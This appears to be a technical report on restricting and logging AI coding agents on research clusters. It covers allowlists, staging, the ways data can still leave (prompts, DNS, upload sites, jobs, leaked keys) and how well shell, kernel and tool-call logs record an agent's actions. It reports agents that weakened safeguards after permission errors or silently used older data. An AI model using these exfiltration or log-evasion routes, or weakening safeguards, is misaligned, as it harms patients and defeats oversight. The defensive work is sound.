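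A fast cluster can still restrict destinations by using a router access list to enforce default deny. The router checks only addresses and ports, so the cluster loses finer control at the border. ESnet (2019) gives the example of accepting traffic only from partner institutions, which is practical on a transfer node because it has so few purposes.

Separate transfer nodes also make the login nodes easier to protect. With bulk traffic moved elsewhere, login nodes carry mostly packages, code and model requests, which a proxy can inspect without much delay. The agent works behind that proxy and has no account on the transfer node. Only the researcher should be able to start a transfer, because an agent that could do so would be able to use the faster and less closely inspected route.

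ESnet notes that some sites mount their central storage as read-only on transfer nodes. This protects the files from alteration but not from exfiltration, since the node can still read everything. To limit exfiltration, a centre could mount only a directory of files that researchers have marked for export.

### What NIST recommends for clusters

The National Institute of Standards and Technology has two final publications on the security of high-performance computing. One is SP 800-223, a reference architecture published in February 2024 by Guo and colleagues, who describe it as a conceptual guide rather than a checklist. They warn against "one size fits all" security and suggest separate controls for external, internal and backend nodes. They also note that data transfer nodes often use a Science DMZ instead of a firewall that all traffic must pass through.

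NIST announced the final version of SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), on May 4, 2026. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. This one, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), adds guidance or discussion to 60 controls for use on clusters.

In the public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, whose final wording may differ, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) route users' connections with outside systems through the access zone, the part of the cluster that holds the login and transfer nodes. Where inspection would slow a large flow, they suggest inspecting a copy instead. This can raise an alarm but cannot stop the transfer, so for exfiltration it works as a recording control.

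The draft also includes the catalogue's control for denying network traffic by default and allowing it by exception, but adds no advice specific to clusters. A centre that follows the draft therefore has to keep an allowlist but gets little help in deciding what to put on it. In July 2026 NIST extended this work to AI data centres with another draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*.

### A worked example from genomics

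Suppose a genomics group uses an agent to write and debug an analysis on a cluster. The analysis compares DNA from patients with a rare disease to public samples, and the patients' data must not leave the cluster. The group starts by recording every destination its software contacts, then marks which ones can accept uploads.

| Destination | Purpose | Direction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | Every step the agent takes | Accepts uploads | Keep for the agent |
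| Package repositories | Python and R tools | Read-only, with a rule that permits only downloads | Move to staging |
| Container registry | Ready-made analysis software | Accepts uploads | Move to staging |
| Reference genome site | Standard human sequence | Read-only | Move to staging |
| Public sequence archive | Comparison samples | Read-only at its download host | Move to staging |
| Controlled-access archive | Patient data from earlier studies | Read-only at its download host | Researcher uses the transfer node |
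| Public code host | Published pipelines, and the group's own code | Accepts uploads | Stage the pipelines; keep the group's code on an internal Git server |
| Variant annotation service | Looks up what is known about each genetic variant | Accepts uploads | Replace with a local database |
| Collaborator's storage | Sharing results | Accepts uploads | Researcher uses the transfer node |
| Licence server on campus | Starts a commercial program | Accepts short messages | Keep for the agent |

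The annotation service is the easiest to misjudge. Each query contains variants found in a patient, so ordinary use sends out the data that the group has to protect, even though the service looks like a reference source. Common annotation tools can work from a downloaded database instead.

"Read-only" is also a matter of degree, because even a request for a download sends some text outward. The group therefore moves the downloads into a staging step that finishes before the agent starts:

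1. The researcher lists the software and data the project needs, with exact versions. Where the source publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, the list includes that as well.
2. A separate staging account downloads everything on the list. It has its own allowlist and cannot read the patients' files, and no agent runs under it.
3. The staging account compares the checksums and builds the software into a container.
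4. It copies the results to a directory that the agent can read but not change.
5. The agent starts with access to the patients' files and a much shorter allowlist.

The order is the same as in the Data Safe Haven, where software goes in before the data does. If one of the packages turns out to be malicious, its installation code runs in a place with no patient data to send. The same package may run again later beside the patients' files, but by then it has very few places to connect to:

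| Destination left for the agent | Location | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | Outside | Host name, for the agent's client, limited to requests that send prompts |
| Internal Git server | On site | This project's repository only |
| Internal package mirror | On site | Downloads of approved packages only |
| Licence server | On site | Fixed address and port |

Only one of the four destinations is outside the institution, and a centre that hosts its own model could remove it. The package mirror lets the agent add a common tool without waiting for another round of staging. The centre should also restrict what the Git server and the mirror may send onward, because any outside host to which they automatically forward data is in effect added to the agent's allowlist.

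Some genomics facilities accept much more work to keep their systems isolated. *Security controls in an integrated Biobank to protect privacy in data sharing* describes the supercomputer of the Japanese TMM biobank, whose three internal networks are not connected to one another or to the internet. Staff carry data between them on portable devices with biometric authentication. An agent could work there only if its model were hosted inside, and someone would have to bring in every new software package by hand.

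### What refusals and approvals cost

Staging covers only what the researcher can foresee. When the agent needs something else, the connection fails and the work waits until someone approves it. Such delays affect agents more than people because agents work in shorter cycles. In the Harvard measurements, the median time between submitting a job and submitting a revised one was 16.3 minutes for agents and 30.1 minutes for people. An approval that takes an eight-hour working day therefore takes as long as about 29 agent cycles. Agents also run through nights and weekends, when there may be nobody to approve a connection.

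A refusal can also change the agent's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues observed agents that responded to a permission error or a missing package by weakening a safeguard instead of fixing the cause. An agent that cannot loosen the network rule may still waste an hour trying, or use an older dataset without making this clear to the researcher. Using the older dataset is arguably worse, because it can affect a published result.

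The Fred Hutch sandbox adds a notice to the agent's instructions explaining that its file access restrictions are deliberate. The notice tells the agent to refuse any request to work around them and to warn the user. According to the *Security Policy*, agents without this notice typically try to repair the environment, which wastes steps and produces false bug reports. A centre could explain network refusals similarly, with an error message that identifies the policy and describes how to request an allowlist entry.

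Arenas and colleagues use the term "workaround breach" for cases in which well-meaning researchers move data somewhere less protected because the approved environment gets in their way. They assume this in their design without measuring how often it happens, but the assumption is plausible, and it implies that rules stricter than the data requires can increase the risk of a leak. They also hold the institution morally responsible for breaches that occur because researchers chose to avoid its facilities, even when policy required their use.

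Sorting requests by risk lets centres reduce the delay without opening the network. A project with public data could get automatic approval to connect to a read-only archive, but a person needs to review any destination that accepts uploads if the project holds patient records. Allowlist entries for a single download can expire after a day.

### One list per project or one per site

A single list for the whole site is easier to maintain, but it has to contain everything that any project needs. If a centre has 100 projects that each need 12 destinations, eight common to all projects and four unique to each, the site list has 8 + (100 × 4) = 408 entries. Each agent can then reach all 408, although its work requires only 12. Many of the extra entries will be other groups' storage, which accepts uploads.

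Separate lists also let the rules change with the sensitivity of the data. Arenas and colleagues assign a tier to each stage of a project instead of to each dataset, because a dataset's sensitivity depends on what researchers combine it with and how they use it. The genomics group could develop its pipeline on public samples with a more permissive list, then switch to the four-entry list before the agent gets access to patients' files. Administrators can delete a project's list when the project ends, whereas nobody is quite sure who still needs an old entry on a site-wide list.

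Most of the work of maintaining project lists can be shared, which weakens the main argument against them, that every list needs an owner. The centre maintains a base list of internal services and common read-only sources, and each project adds its own few entries with a named owner and an end date. A project with sensitive data can also drop parts of the base list. The operators in the RSE TRE Community's notes also proposed sharing approved package lists between institutions, so that each one need not repeat the same checks. They had no solution for handling versions. Approving one release of a package gives no assurance about the next, so a shared list would have to name exact versions and somebody would have to keep it current.

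Project lists also work only where the network can distinguish one project from another. It can do this in a TRE workspace, a virtual machine used for one project, or a compute job that runs in a container with its own network rules. Shared login nodes don't provide this separation, because one researcher may work on several projects there under the same account. For agents on login nodes, the centre can apply the stricter site-wide list or start each agent in a container that belongs to a single project.

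## How data can still leave under an allowlist

The genomics group's allowlist let its agent reach four destinations, and a compromised agent could still send data to some of them. NVIDIA advises operators to treat every allowed endpoint as a potential exfiltration path, since an agent can send files, keys or its conversation history to any host it can reach. Data can also leave by paths that are not on the list, through name lookups, other machines or people. A centre can narrow each of these paths but can rarely close one completely.

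### The model endpoint

An agent that uses a cloud model must send it file contents and command output, so when a compromised agent sends sensitive data to the model, the traffic looks much like an ordinary session. Path rules can limit the kind of request, but they cannot distinguish prompts containing data that should not leave from other prompts.

Hosting the model on site keeps prompts inside the institution, and NVIDIA recommends a local model for sensitive workloads. A provider's contract can shorten retention, but the data still passes through systems the centre does not run. *FIRST* (2025), which presents a toolkit for serving language models from research clusters, states that the large commercial clouds can match a cluster's performance but remain outside the institution's data governance.

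Where the model runs also affects cost and quality. *STREAM* (Nassar and Apanasevich, 2026) compares three options. A researcher's own machine is free and private, but its hardware limits the size of the model. A computing centre has powerful processors and keeps data within the institution, but it sits behind firewalls and mostly serves batch jobs. Commercial clouds offer the strongest models, but at significant cost and with retention policies that Nassar and Apanasevich consider unsuitable for sensitive research data. In their measurements, a reply began after 0.26 seconds on the local machine, 0.54 seconds from the centre and 1.68 seconds from the cloud. A model at the centre therefore need not feel slow, although these figures don't show how well it would complete a long agent task. The centre also has to keep processors available for the model, because most model-serving software is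 designed for a server that is always on.

*Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a design by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) for patient data. An institution gets its own infrastructure inside the centre and can run a model service there, so patient records never leave CSCS. Because the institution keeps control of the data and the software, its own staff have to run the service.

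An on-site model server collects prompts from many projects, so it needs short log retention, separation between projects and its own outbound allowlist. Some systems, such as Nassar and Apanasevich's, combine on-site and cloud models. A centre should turn off the cloud option for sensitive projects, or prompts may leave from a server that the agent's allowlist does not cover. It should also remove any entries in the agent's allowlist that only the cloud service needed. For example, NVIDIA's preset for Claude Code allows connections to addresses for telemetry and crash reports as well as for the model.

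If a project has to use a cloud model, the most effective measure is to limit which files the agent can read. A gateway can also scan prompts for text that looks like a key or a patient identifier. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes simple pattern filters as trivial to deploy but easy to evade. They are still worth having for accidental leaks, where nobody is trying to evade them.

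### Keeping keys out of the agent's reach

An agent usually needs a key for the model service, and often others for code hosts or storage. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found 12 keys in a shell start-up file. Any program running under the account can normally read such a file. The design moves the keys to a separate proxy. Anthropic describes the same pattern for Claude Code, where a proxy outside the agent's environment adds the key to each request.

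*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a strict version of such a proxy. The agent's virtual machine holds a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy substitutes the key only for exact host names and only in one header, a labelled field at the start of a request. If either the placeholder or the key appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It also removes the key from responses, in case a server sends it back.

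The model endpoint serves all of the provider's customers, so a rule for its host name cannot distinguish the centre's account from anyone else's. NVIDIA's router strips out any key the agent supplies and adds the configured one, so every prompt goes through the centre's account, under the retention terms the centre agreed to. For the same reason, NVIDIA tells operators not to add model providers' hosts to the network policy directly.

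*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway that authorizes agents' actions, ranks this kind of key storage above a locked-down network as protection against tools that bypass the gateway. The reasoning is that the agent's machine then has no long-lived keys to lose. This argument is convincing for keys, but an agent without keys can still send out patient records it can read. It can also ask the proxy to do anything the hidden key permits, so each key still needs narrow rights.

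### Allowed sites that accept uploads

Docker tells users to allow only domains they trust with their data, because a broad entry such as GitHub covers content posted by anyone and could be used to exfiltrate data. General-purpose lists contain many such entries. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted environments, used a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code on the web. That length makes sense for a test that has to support many tasks, but the list also includes OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many model providers. A project with sensitive data does not need that access.

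A short list can be permissive too. *Caging the Agents* gives each type of agent its own list. The one for operations agents has just three entries, but two are for Slack and Telegram, messaging services that accept text and files. Search services are an easily overlooked route for data to leave, since every query sends text to an outside company. NVIDIA's preset for one search service limits which programs and paths an agent can use, but the agent still chooses the wording of the query.

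Download-only rules work well for sites the agent only reads from. Cloud storage is more difficult, since a centre may need to allow uploads to its own account while blocking access to other accounts on the same service. *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, includes a policy for the private connection between a customer's network and Amazon's S3 storage. The policy blocks every operation on storage that belongs to another organization. As written, it would also block downloads from public archives that other institutions keep in S3, so a research centre would have to add an exception for reading from named archives.

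Some sites fetch other web addresses on a user's behalf. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a reconstruction of an episode in which agents coordinated without anyone intending it, concludes that a host allowlist does not control the final destination when an allowed host will fetch arbitrary addresses. Centres should leave such sites off the list. If agents need web pages, the centre can run its own retrieval service that follows the agent's allowlist and explicitly refuses other addresses. According to *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, silently emptying a response wastes more agent time than an explicit refusal, because the program waiting for the response hangs.

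### Name lookups

A domain name system (DNS) lookup sends the hostname being looked up to a DNS server, which may pass it on to an outside server responsible for that domain. An agent can put data in the hostname, so small amounts can leave even if the firewall would block the connection that follows. AWS warns that lookups through its own DNS service bypass the network path its firewall inspects. These lookups need a separate allowlist.

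Azure TRE, Microsoft's open-source software for building trusted research environments (TREs) in its cloud, has a DNS security policy. According to Microsoft's *Enabling DNS Security Policy*, an administrator turns it on in the main configuration file. The policy then permits lookups only for a built-in list of domains that the TRE needs for its basic functions, and logs every request. The administrator may have to add domains, because the list does not yet cover everything that workspace services need. A ready-made log search helps by showing which lookups the policy blocked.

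Once the policy is on, it always covers the TRE's core network, but it covers a project workspace only if someone selects an option when deploying that workspace. A workspace outside the policy can look up any domain. This default suits agents poorly because they would run in a workspace beside the project's data. An operator should make the option compulsory for any workspace that hosts an agent.

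An allowlist that filters domain lookups is cheap, but it cannot control connections that involve no lookup, so it needs to be paired with a firewall that restricts the connections themselves. AWS's *Network architecture*, which documents a sample system for coding agents, estimates that the filter costs under a dollar a month and the firewall about $274 a month per endpoint. That is a modest price for a centre that holds patient records. AWS considers the filter alone acceptable for a confused agent but not for a sophisticated adversary. It advises running the filter in a log-only mode for one or two weeks, then adding missing domains before blocking starts. The sample system permits all lookups if the filter has a fault, so that an outage does not interrupt sessions of up to eight hours. A centre with sensitive data would do better to block lookups and accept the interruption.

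AWS updated its documentation to make clear that Sandbox mode in its code interpreter for agents allowed name lookups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*.

A simpler option for a centre that sends all agent traffic through a forward proxy is to turn off outside lookups on the agent's machine. The proxy handles those lookups, ideally after approving each name, so the machine needs to look up only internal names.

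### Internal services with wider access

An internal service on the allowlist can send data off site, even though the agent's own traffic stays on site, if the service has more network access than the agent and acts on the agent's requests. The genomics group's Git server would have that extra access if it forwarded data, and a workflow service may exchange data with outside partners.

The main remedy is to give every such service its own outbound allowlist and turn off forwarding for projects with sensitive data. If other users depend on forwarding, a separate copy for agents is easier to check than a growing set of exceptions.

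Docker's older sandboxes and NVIDIA's OpenShell both block private network addresses by default, so an administrator must explicitly allow most internal services. NVIDIA treats each exception as a change to a security boundary. In a commercial cloud, the metadata service needs particular care because it can issue credentials to programs running on a machine. OpenShell always blocks the metadata service's usual address, and NVIDIA tells operators not to open it just because a program looks for credentials there.

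The gateways that keep credentials away from agents are internal services with wide access. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no route to the interface that controls the cluster. It sends requests through a gateway to tool servers, which hold the credentials and carry out the actions. This limits the agent to what the tool servers offer, so a broadly written tool would undo much of the benefit. A tool that returns the status of one job is much safer than one that accepts any command.

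Supporting components may also sit outside the agent's network policy. AWS's sample system leaves the program that starts agent sessions and those that handle users' requests outside it, to avoid extra cost and slower starts. That is reasonable if these programs never run the agent's commands, but the centre should still check what session data they handle and where they can send it.

### Jobs and machines outside the policy

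*Permission Denied* enforces its allowlist with a firewall rule tied to the agent's user account, and the rule also covers any program the agent starts. This works well on a single machine, but on a cluster the scheduler starts batch jobs, often on a different node and perhaps hours later. A job the agent submitted therefore runs outside the agent's sandbox, with whatever network access the compute node has.

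If compute nodes have no route out, jobs running on them cannot connect to outside hosts. Otherwise, the centre can apply default deny to all compute nodes or reserve a group of them with a strict allowlist for agents' jobs. Reserving nodes disturbs other users less, but the scheduler has to identify which jobs came from an agent. If agents have a separate account, the scheduler can confine that account to the reserved nodes. A submission service outside the sandbox could instead add the restriction to each job. It would stand between the agent and the cluster, much as Podala Narasimha's tool servers do. The sandbox should also block remote logins to other nodes, since each node may have a different network policy.

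Data can also leave through scripts the agent writes. Nodes share a file system, so such a script may later run in the researcher's own session, where the agent's restrictions do not apply. Researchers can reduce this risk by running these scripts only inside the sandbox until someone has reviewed them. Review will not catch everything, particularly in a long script or one that installs other packages.

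### Outputs that people carry out

Researchers regularly move figures, tables, notebooks and trained models off the systems where they made them. These files may contain sensitive data that an agent put there, and the allowlist does not apply when a person makes the transfer. Data can leave this way without an attack. A computational notebook stores results alongside its code, so one that an agent used for debugging may contain rows of patient data. The agent's conversation history often contains similar material, and a researcher might attach it to a request for technical help.

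In a TRE, staff review outputs before release, but on an ordinary cluster the researcher usually has to do this. It helps to export only from a directory that the agent cannot write to, clear stored results from notebooks, and rerun reviewed code to produce final tables. Plain text and simple images are easier to check than formats with hidden fields or attachments. Trained models are the hardest to check, because they can retain details of individual records that a reviewer would not find by opening the file. A TRE can keep such models inside or require a specialist assessment.

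Agents also make it easy to produce more outputs than anyone can check carefully. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each file, 60 files take ten hours. Limiting the number of files per request gives the reviewer a better chance of noticing a problem and encourages researchers to export only what they need.

### What a volume cap can do

A volume cap limits how much data an agent may send out in a given period. The minimum time to move a dataset is its size divided by the cap. The following examples use decimal units:

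| Data | Size | Time under 10 MB a day | Time under 200 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research dataset | 2 TB | 200,000 days | 10,000 days |
| Records of 5,000 patients, 2 KB each | 10 MB | 1 day | Less than 1 day |
| Key file | 4 KB | One request | One request |

Under a cap of 10 MB a day, stealing the whole 2 TB dataset would take more than 500 years, but the cap would also stop ordinary agent work. The fifty-request session in the earlier example sent about 14 MB, most of it repeated text, and would be cut off after 41 requests. A cap of 200 MB a day would allow 14 such sessions daily, and stealing the dataset would still take about 27 years. A gateway that can read the prompts could in principle count only new text, which would reduce the session's counted traffic to about half a megabyte and make the 10 MB cap practical.

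The cap has to apply to a whole project. If 50 agents can each send 200 MB a day, together they can send 10 GB a day, and a transfer that would take one agent 27 years would take 200 days.

Rinberg and colleagues study a related problem, in which an attacker controls a model server and hides the model's weights in its replies. Their method checks whether the replies match what the model would normally produce. In tests on one 30-billion-parameter model, it limited the attacker to less than 0.5% of the traffic for carrying stolen data. They estimate that stealing one terabyte from a busy server would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The method does not transfer directly to an agent's prompts, since nobody can predict what a researcher's files should contain.

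Their distinction between fast and slow leaks is still useful here. Staff may have no time to respond to a very fast leak, but they have a chance to intervene in one that takes days or weeks. A leak that takes years may be worthless to someone stealing model weights, because newer models soon overtake the stolen one. Genetic data, however, stays sensitive for a person's whole life, so a slow leak of patient records still does harm. Any practical cap on outbound data does little to protect small datasets and nothing to protect keys.

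### When a leaked key opens the data from outside

A leaked key can also make the cap irrelevant to the bulk data. Suppose a 4 KB key for the project's cloud storage leaves in a single prompt. Anyone who obtains it can connect to the storage service from their own computer, bypassing the agent's allowlist and cap. At one gigabit per second, they could copy 2 TB in about four and a half hours.

Short-lived keys reduce the time available for copying data out. A key that expires after an hour would allow at most 450 GB at that speed, and only if someone used it as soon as the agent received it. A key valid for 90 days would leave enough time to copy the full dataset many times. Expiry helps only if the agent cannot renew the key, so the proxy should hold the longer-lived credential used to issue new keys.

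Even an hour is long enough to copy a small dataset, so the key should also be restricted by network location. AWS uses the term data perimeter for a set of rules that allow only trusted identities to use trusted resources "from expected networks". With such a rule, the storage service rejects even a valid key if the request comes from outside the centre's network. SSH certificates, which serve as temporary credentials for logging in to the cluster, can specify an expiry time and permitted source addresses.

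If a whole campus shares one public address, a location rule for that address accepts requests from every computer on campus. A rule for the project's own private network is much more restrictive, but it may prevent a researcher from working while travelling.

A compromised agent inside the expected network can still use the key. The key should therefore allow reading only the data that the current task needs, with no right to change who else has access. Any data the agent reads this way then has to leave through one of the paths that the centre has already narrowed:

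| Path | Data most at risk | Measure that narrows it | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint in a provider's cloud | Keys, small datasets and any file the agent reads | On-site model; otherwise fewer readable files, a fixed account and a volume cap | Sensitive text in permitted prompts |
| Allowed sites that accept uploads | Bulk data, code and keys | Download-only rules, limits to the centre's own accounts, or removal from the list | Uploads to approved accounts, and text in search queries |
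| Name lookups | Keys and other short text | Lookup allowlist, or no outside lookups from the agent's machine | Lookups within permitted domains |
| Internal services with wider access | Whatever the service accepts or can read | A separate outbound allowlist for each service, with forwarding turned off | Misuse of functions the service legitimately offers |
| Other nodes and batch jobs | Bulk data on the shared file system | Default deny on compute nodes, or reserved nodes for agents' jobs | Agent-written code that a researcher runs elsewhere |
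| Outputs that people carry out | Individual records in tables, notebooks and models | Output review, simple formats and a separate export directory | Details that a reviewer misses |
| Outside access with a leaked key | All data the key can open | Short life, narrow rights and a fixed network location | Use from inside the permitted network before the key expires |

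## What shell logging records and what it misses

Any workable allowlist leaves some routes out of a research system open, so a centre also needs a record of what its agents do. Network logs supply part of that record. *Looking for Ghosts in the Machine* (Campbell, 2015) lists three limits of analysing only the network: encryption increasingly hides what traffic contains, some activity does not involve the network, and some attacks depend on an application's internal state. Campbell turned to monitoring on the computers themselves to address some of these limits.

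The shell, a session recorder or the operating system's kernel can record commands, and the job scheduler and the agent client keep related records. There is little research on how well these records work for agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by main subject and put only one under execution provenance and auditability.

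### A script to follow through the logs

Suppose a researcher asks an agent on a login node for yesterday's rainfall at a weather station. The agent writes this script and saves it as `rain.py`:

```python
import csv
from urllib.request import urlopen

with open("stations.csv") as f:
    station = next(csv.DictReader(f))["id"]

print(urlopen("https://weather.example/rain/" + station).read().decode())
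```

The agent then runs `python rain.py`. The script reads one file, sends one request to a public weather service and prints the answer. Someone checking this work would want to know the command, the script's contents, the file it read and where it connected.

### Who writes each log

Shell history is the most familiar record but the least useful for tracking what an agent did. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, saves the commands a person types to a file in their home directory, with times if that setting is on. The user can edit or delete this file, and so can an agent running under the user's account. Agent clients also tend to run each command in a new non-interactive shell, for which Bash saves no history by default, so the file may show that the researcher started an agent but nothing the agent did afterwards.

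A session recorder captures the text exchanged between a user and the system. NERSC, a large US Department of Energy computing centre, builds one into its SSH server, the program that accepts remote logins. According to Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation*, each record contains a time, identifiers for the server and the session, network addresses, and the text that the user typed or the system returned. To limit the volume, the server by default keeps only the first 15 lines or 64 kilobytes of output after each input. It sends the records to a separate analysis system so that users cannot alter them.

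How much of an agent's work reaches this recorder depends on where the client runs. If the client runs on the login node, the SSH connection carries the researcher's prompts and whatever the client displays, but the client runs its commands locally. If the client runs on a laptop and logs in to the cluster for each command, the SSH server receives every command. *Instrumented SSH*, NERSC's early report on the project, lists commands and file transfers from such non-interactive sessions among the data the recorder captures.

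Linux can also log program starts in the kernel, whichever shell or client requested them. A program makes a system call, a request to the kernel, whenever it needs to start another program, open a file or use the network. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on system auditing, explains that the Linux Audit framework compares these calls with preset rules and records each match in a memory buffer, which a background program empties. That program is usually auditd, which writes the records to disk. A program-start record gives the time, the program's path and arguments, the working directory, the account, and the process numbers of the program and its parent. It also includes the account the user originally logged in with, even if they have since switched to another. Changing the rules or the stored log requires administrator rights.

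eBPF, short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, is a newer way to collect kernel records. It lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel, which checks them for safety first. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), a tracing program runs when a kernel function starts or finishes and can read all of its arguments. The fields vary by tool, but they can include the process, its account and container, the files it opened, and the address and port of each connection. By default, ordinary users cannot load or remove these programs.

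In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) favour recording activity at the kernel's security checks rather than at the point where a system call arrives. By the time of the check, the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments, so the record is more likely to match what the kernel did. A tool that runs after the other checks also records only the operations they allowed.

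The scheduler keeps a database entry for each job. In Slurm, the entry lists the job number, user, project account, nodes, start and end times, and exit status. Recent versions can also store the submission command and batch script. A Slurm service writes the entries, and an ordinary user cannot rewrite a finished job's history. Work on a login node does not appear in the database.

The tool-call log is the agent client's record of the actions the model requested. It usually contains the time, the tool, its arguments and the output returned to the model. The surrounding conversation often shows why the model issued the command, which no kernel record can show. However, the log is easy to alter. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that the program under audit writes the log into files that its own tools can modify. Investigators can compare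 the tool-call log with a separate log from a check that runs before each command, such as USC CARC's.

For the rainfall script, the logs would contain the following:

| Log | Command | Script's contents | File read | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell history | Usually missing | No | No | No |
| Session recording, with the client on the login node | If the client displays it | If the client displays them | No | No |
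| Kernel record of program starts | Yes | No | No | No |
| eBPF tracing of programs, files and connections | Yes | No | Yes | Address and port |
| Scheduler record | Only if it ran as a job | Only the batch script | No | No |
| Tool-call log | Yes | Yes, because the agent wrote the script through the client | Only as text in the script | Only as text in the script |

Answering all four questions requires both the tool-call log and an eBPF trace. This script names its file and its destination, but many ordinary scripts read both from a settings file, so neither appears in the script's text. If the login node uses a forward proxy, the eBPF trace records the proxy's address, and the proxy log records the name of the weather service.

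The script is the easiest piece to lose, since the agent or the researcher may edit it after it runs. A centre can keep a copy of each script an agent runs, or at least a digital fingerprint that shows whether a surviving copy matches the script that ran.

### Interpreters and notebooks

A program-start log has one entry for `python rain.py`, however long the script runs. Everything Python does happens inside that process, unless the script starts another program.

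Notebooks make this gap much wider. *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018) explains that a notebook server normally runs as the user and passes code over network sockets to a separate process called a kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). An agent that runs 40 notebook cells in an afternoon may leave only one program-start record, from when the Jupyter kernel started. An SSH recorder may record nothing, because people usually reach notebooks through a web browser.

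Computing centres have been uneasy about notebooks for some time. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that policy at the San Diego Supercomputer Center treats a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account". The paper mostly addresses who can connect. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) still listed auditing and logging of user activity as additional work that shared notebooks at NERSC might need.

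Tracing file openings and network connections records some of what shell logging misses, because an interpreter needs the operating system to do both. The trace does not include the code itself. To record that, the notebook server can save each cell to a protected log before passing it to the kernel, or the centre can require agents to put their code in script files and run those. Requiring script files suits sensitive projects better, because it needs no changes to Jupyter and leaves the group with code that someone else can rerun.

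### What the records show about data

Even a full kernel trace of the rainfall script would show only that Python opened `stations.csv` and then connected to an outside address, not whether the request contained one station number or more of the file.

*eAudit*, a 2024 paper by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, describes a logging tool of the same name that records all the arguments of 80 kinds of system call except the data being read or written. The logs can therefore include the size of the transfer a program requested, but not its content. As with volume alarms, size helps detect the theft of bulk data but not of access keys, which are short.

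Recording the content too would create a second copy of the research data, and when a connection is encrypted, the kernel normally handles only ciphertext. Limiting which files the agent can open is more practical. The log is much more helpful to an investigator if a process read two files before it connected than if it read 4,000, though the process may also have received data from other processes.

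### Telling the agent from its user

An agent normally runs under its user's account, so the kernel records the same account whether the researcher typed a command or the agent ran it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes responsibility attribution among five dimensions of auditability, and attribution is much harder when the researcher and agent share an account. A centre that cannot tell their commands apart may reset the researcher's password when the cause was a web page the agent had read.

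Process records can often separate an agent's commands from a person's. Each record of a program start includes the parent process, so an analyst can follow the chain back to the agent client, as the Harvard measurements of agent use did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) automates this with eBPF. It follows every process that descends from the client and reads the model traffic as the client encrypts or decrypts it. It then links a model reply to a system event if the event follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name, address or command from the reply appears in the event. This still leaves many events for a person to review. When six agents worked together on one code repository, AgentSight produced 3,153 events after merging related ones.

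This method loses track of work that starts later from outside the agent's process tree, such as a scheduled task. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool, addresses this by giving each new prompt a label in the kernel and passing it on to the processes, files and connections that follow from the prompt. If another program opens a labelled file the next day, that program picks up the label, and the record leads back to the original prompt.

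Bao and colleagues recovered the link in both cases they tried. They acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. Both errors seem likely on a cluster. A researcher who opens an agent's script in an editor could pick up its label. A label in one node's kernel also does not automatically follow the file to another node.

Giving the agent a separate account is simpler than process tracking and probably better for most centres. The account name then appears in kernel records, scheduler entries and file ownership on every node, so staff don't have to infer which actions were the agent's. The centre has to link each agent account to a responsible researcher and arrange access to shared project files, which is extra but familiar work. Process tracking is still useful where researchers insist on running agents under their own accounts.

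### Overhead and lost records

Detailed kernel logging can slow a system down, lose records, or both. *Ellipsis* explains that records are lost when the buffer overflows because programs generate them faster than the background program can clear it.

To measure this, Sekar and colleagues used benchmarks with a known number of system calls. One imitated the file activity of a mail server, and the other repeatedly started a tiny program. On a two-core machine, auditd lost no records, but it slowed the first benchmark about eightfold and the second about fivefold. Sysdig, another widely used tool, captured everything only when the benchmarks ran about three times slower than normal. On a 12-core machine, Sysdig lost more than 95% of records in the worst case.

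eAudit lost none, even at about 17 million calls a second. Most of its advantage comes from batching. Placing a record in the shared queue takes about 0.8 microseconds and waking the program that writes the log takes about 2.9, so doing both for every call costs 3.7 microseconds. eAudit queues records in groups of 100 and wakes the writer once every 800 calls, which brings the average to

0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds per call.

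Houssel and colleagues later tested several tools with 50,000 connections, files or program starts at a time. The table lists some of their results alongside the others. The overhead figures use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Tool | Tested by | Workload | Cost | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | Sekar and colleagues | File and program-start benchmarks | 5 to 8 times slower | None |
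| SPADE, which uses auditd | Houssel and colleagues | Network, file and program-start benchmarks | 13.4% more processor time for program starts | 91–99% |
| eAudit | Sekar and colleagues | File and program-start benchmarks | Processor time equal to 4–5% of the benchmark's | None |
| eAudit | Houssel and colleagues | Network and file benchmarks | 5.9% and 12% more processor time | None |
| AgentSight | Zheng, Yu and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks, three runs each | 0.4–4.9% longer | Not reported |
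| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks, five runs each | 4.5–8.0% longer | Not reported |

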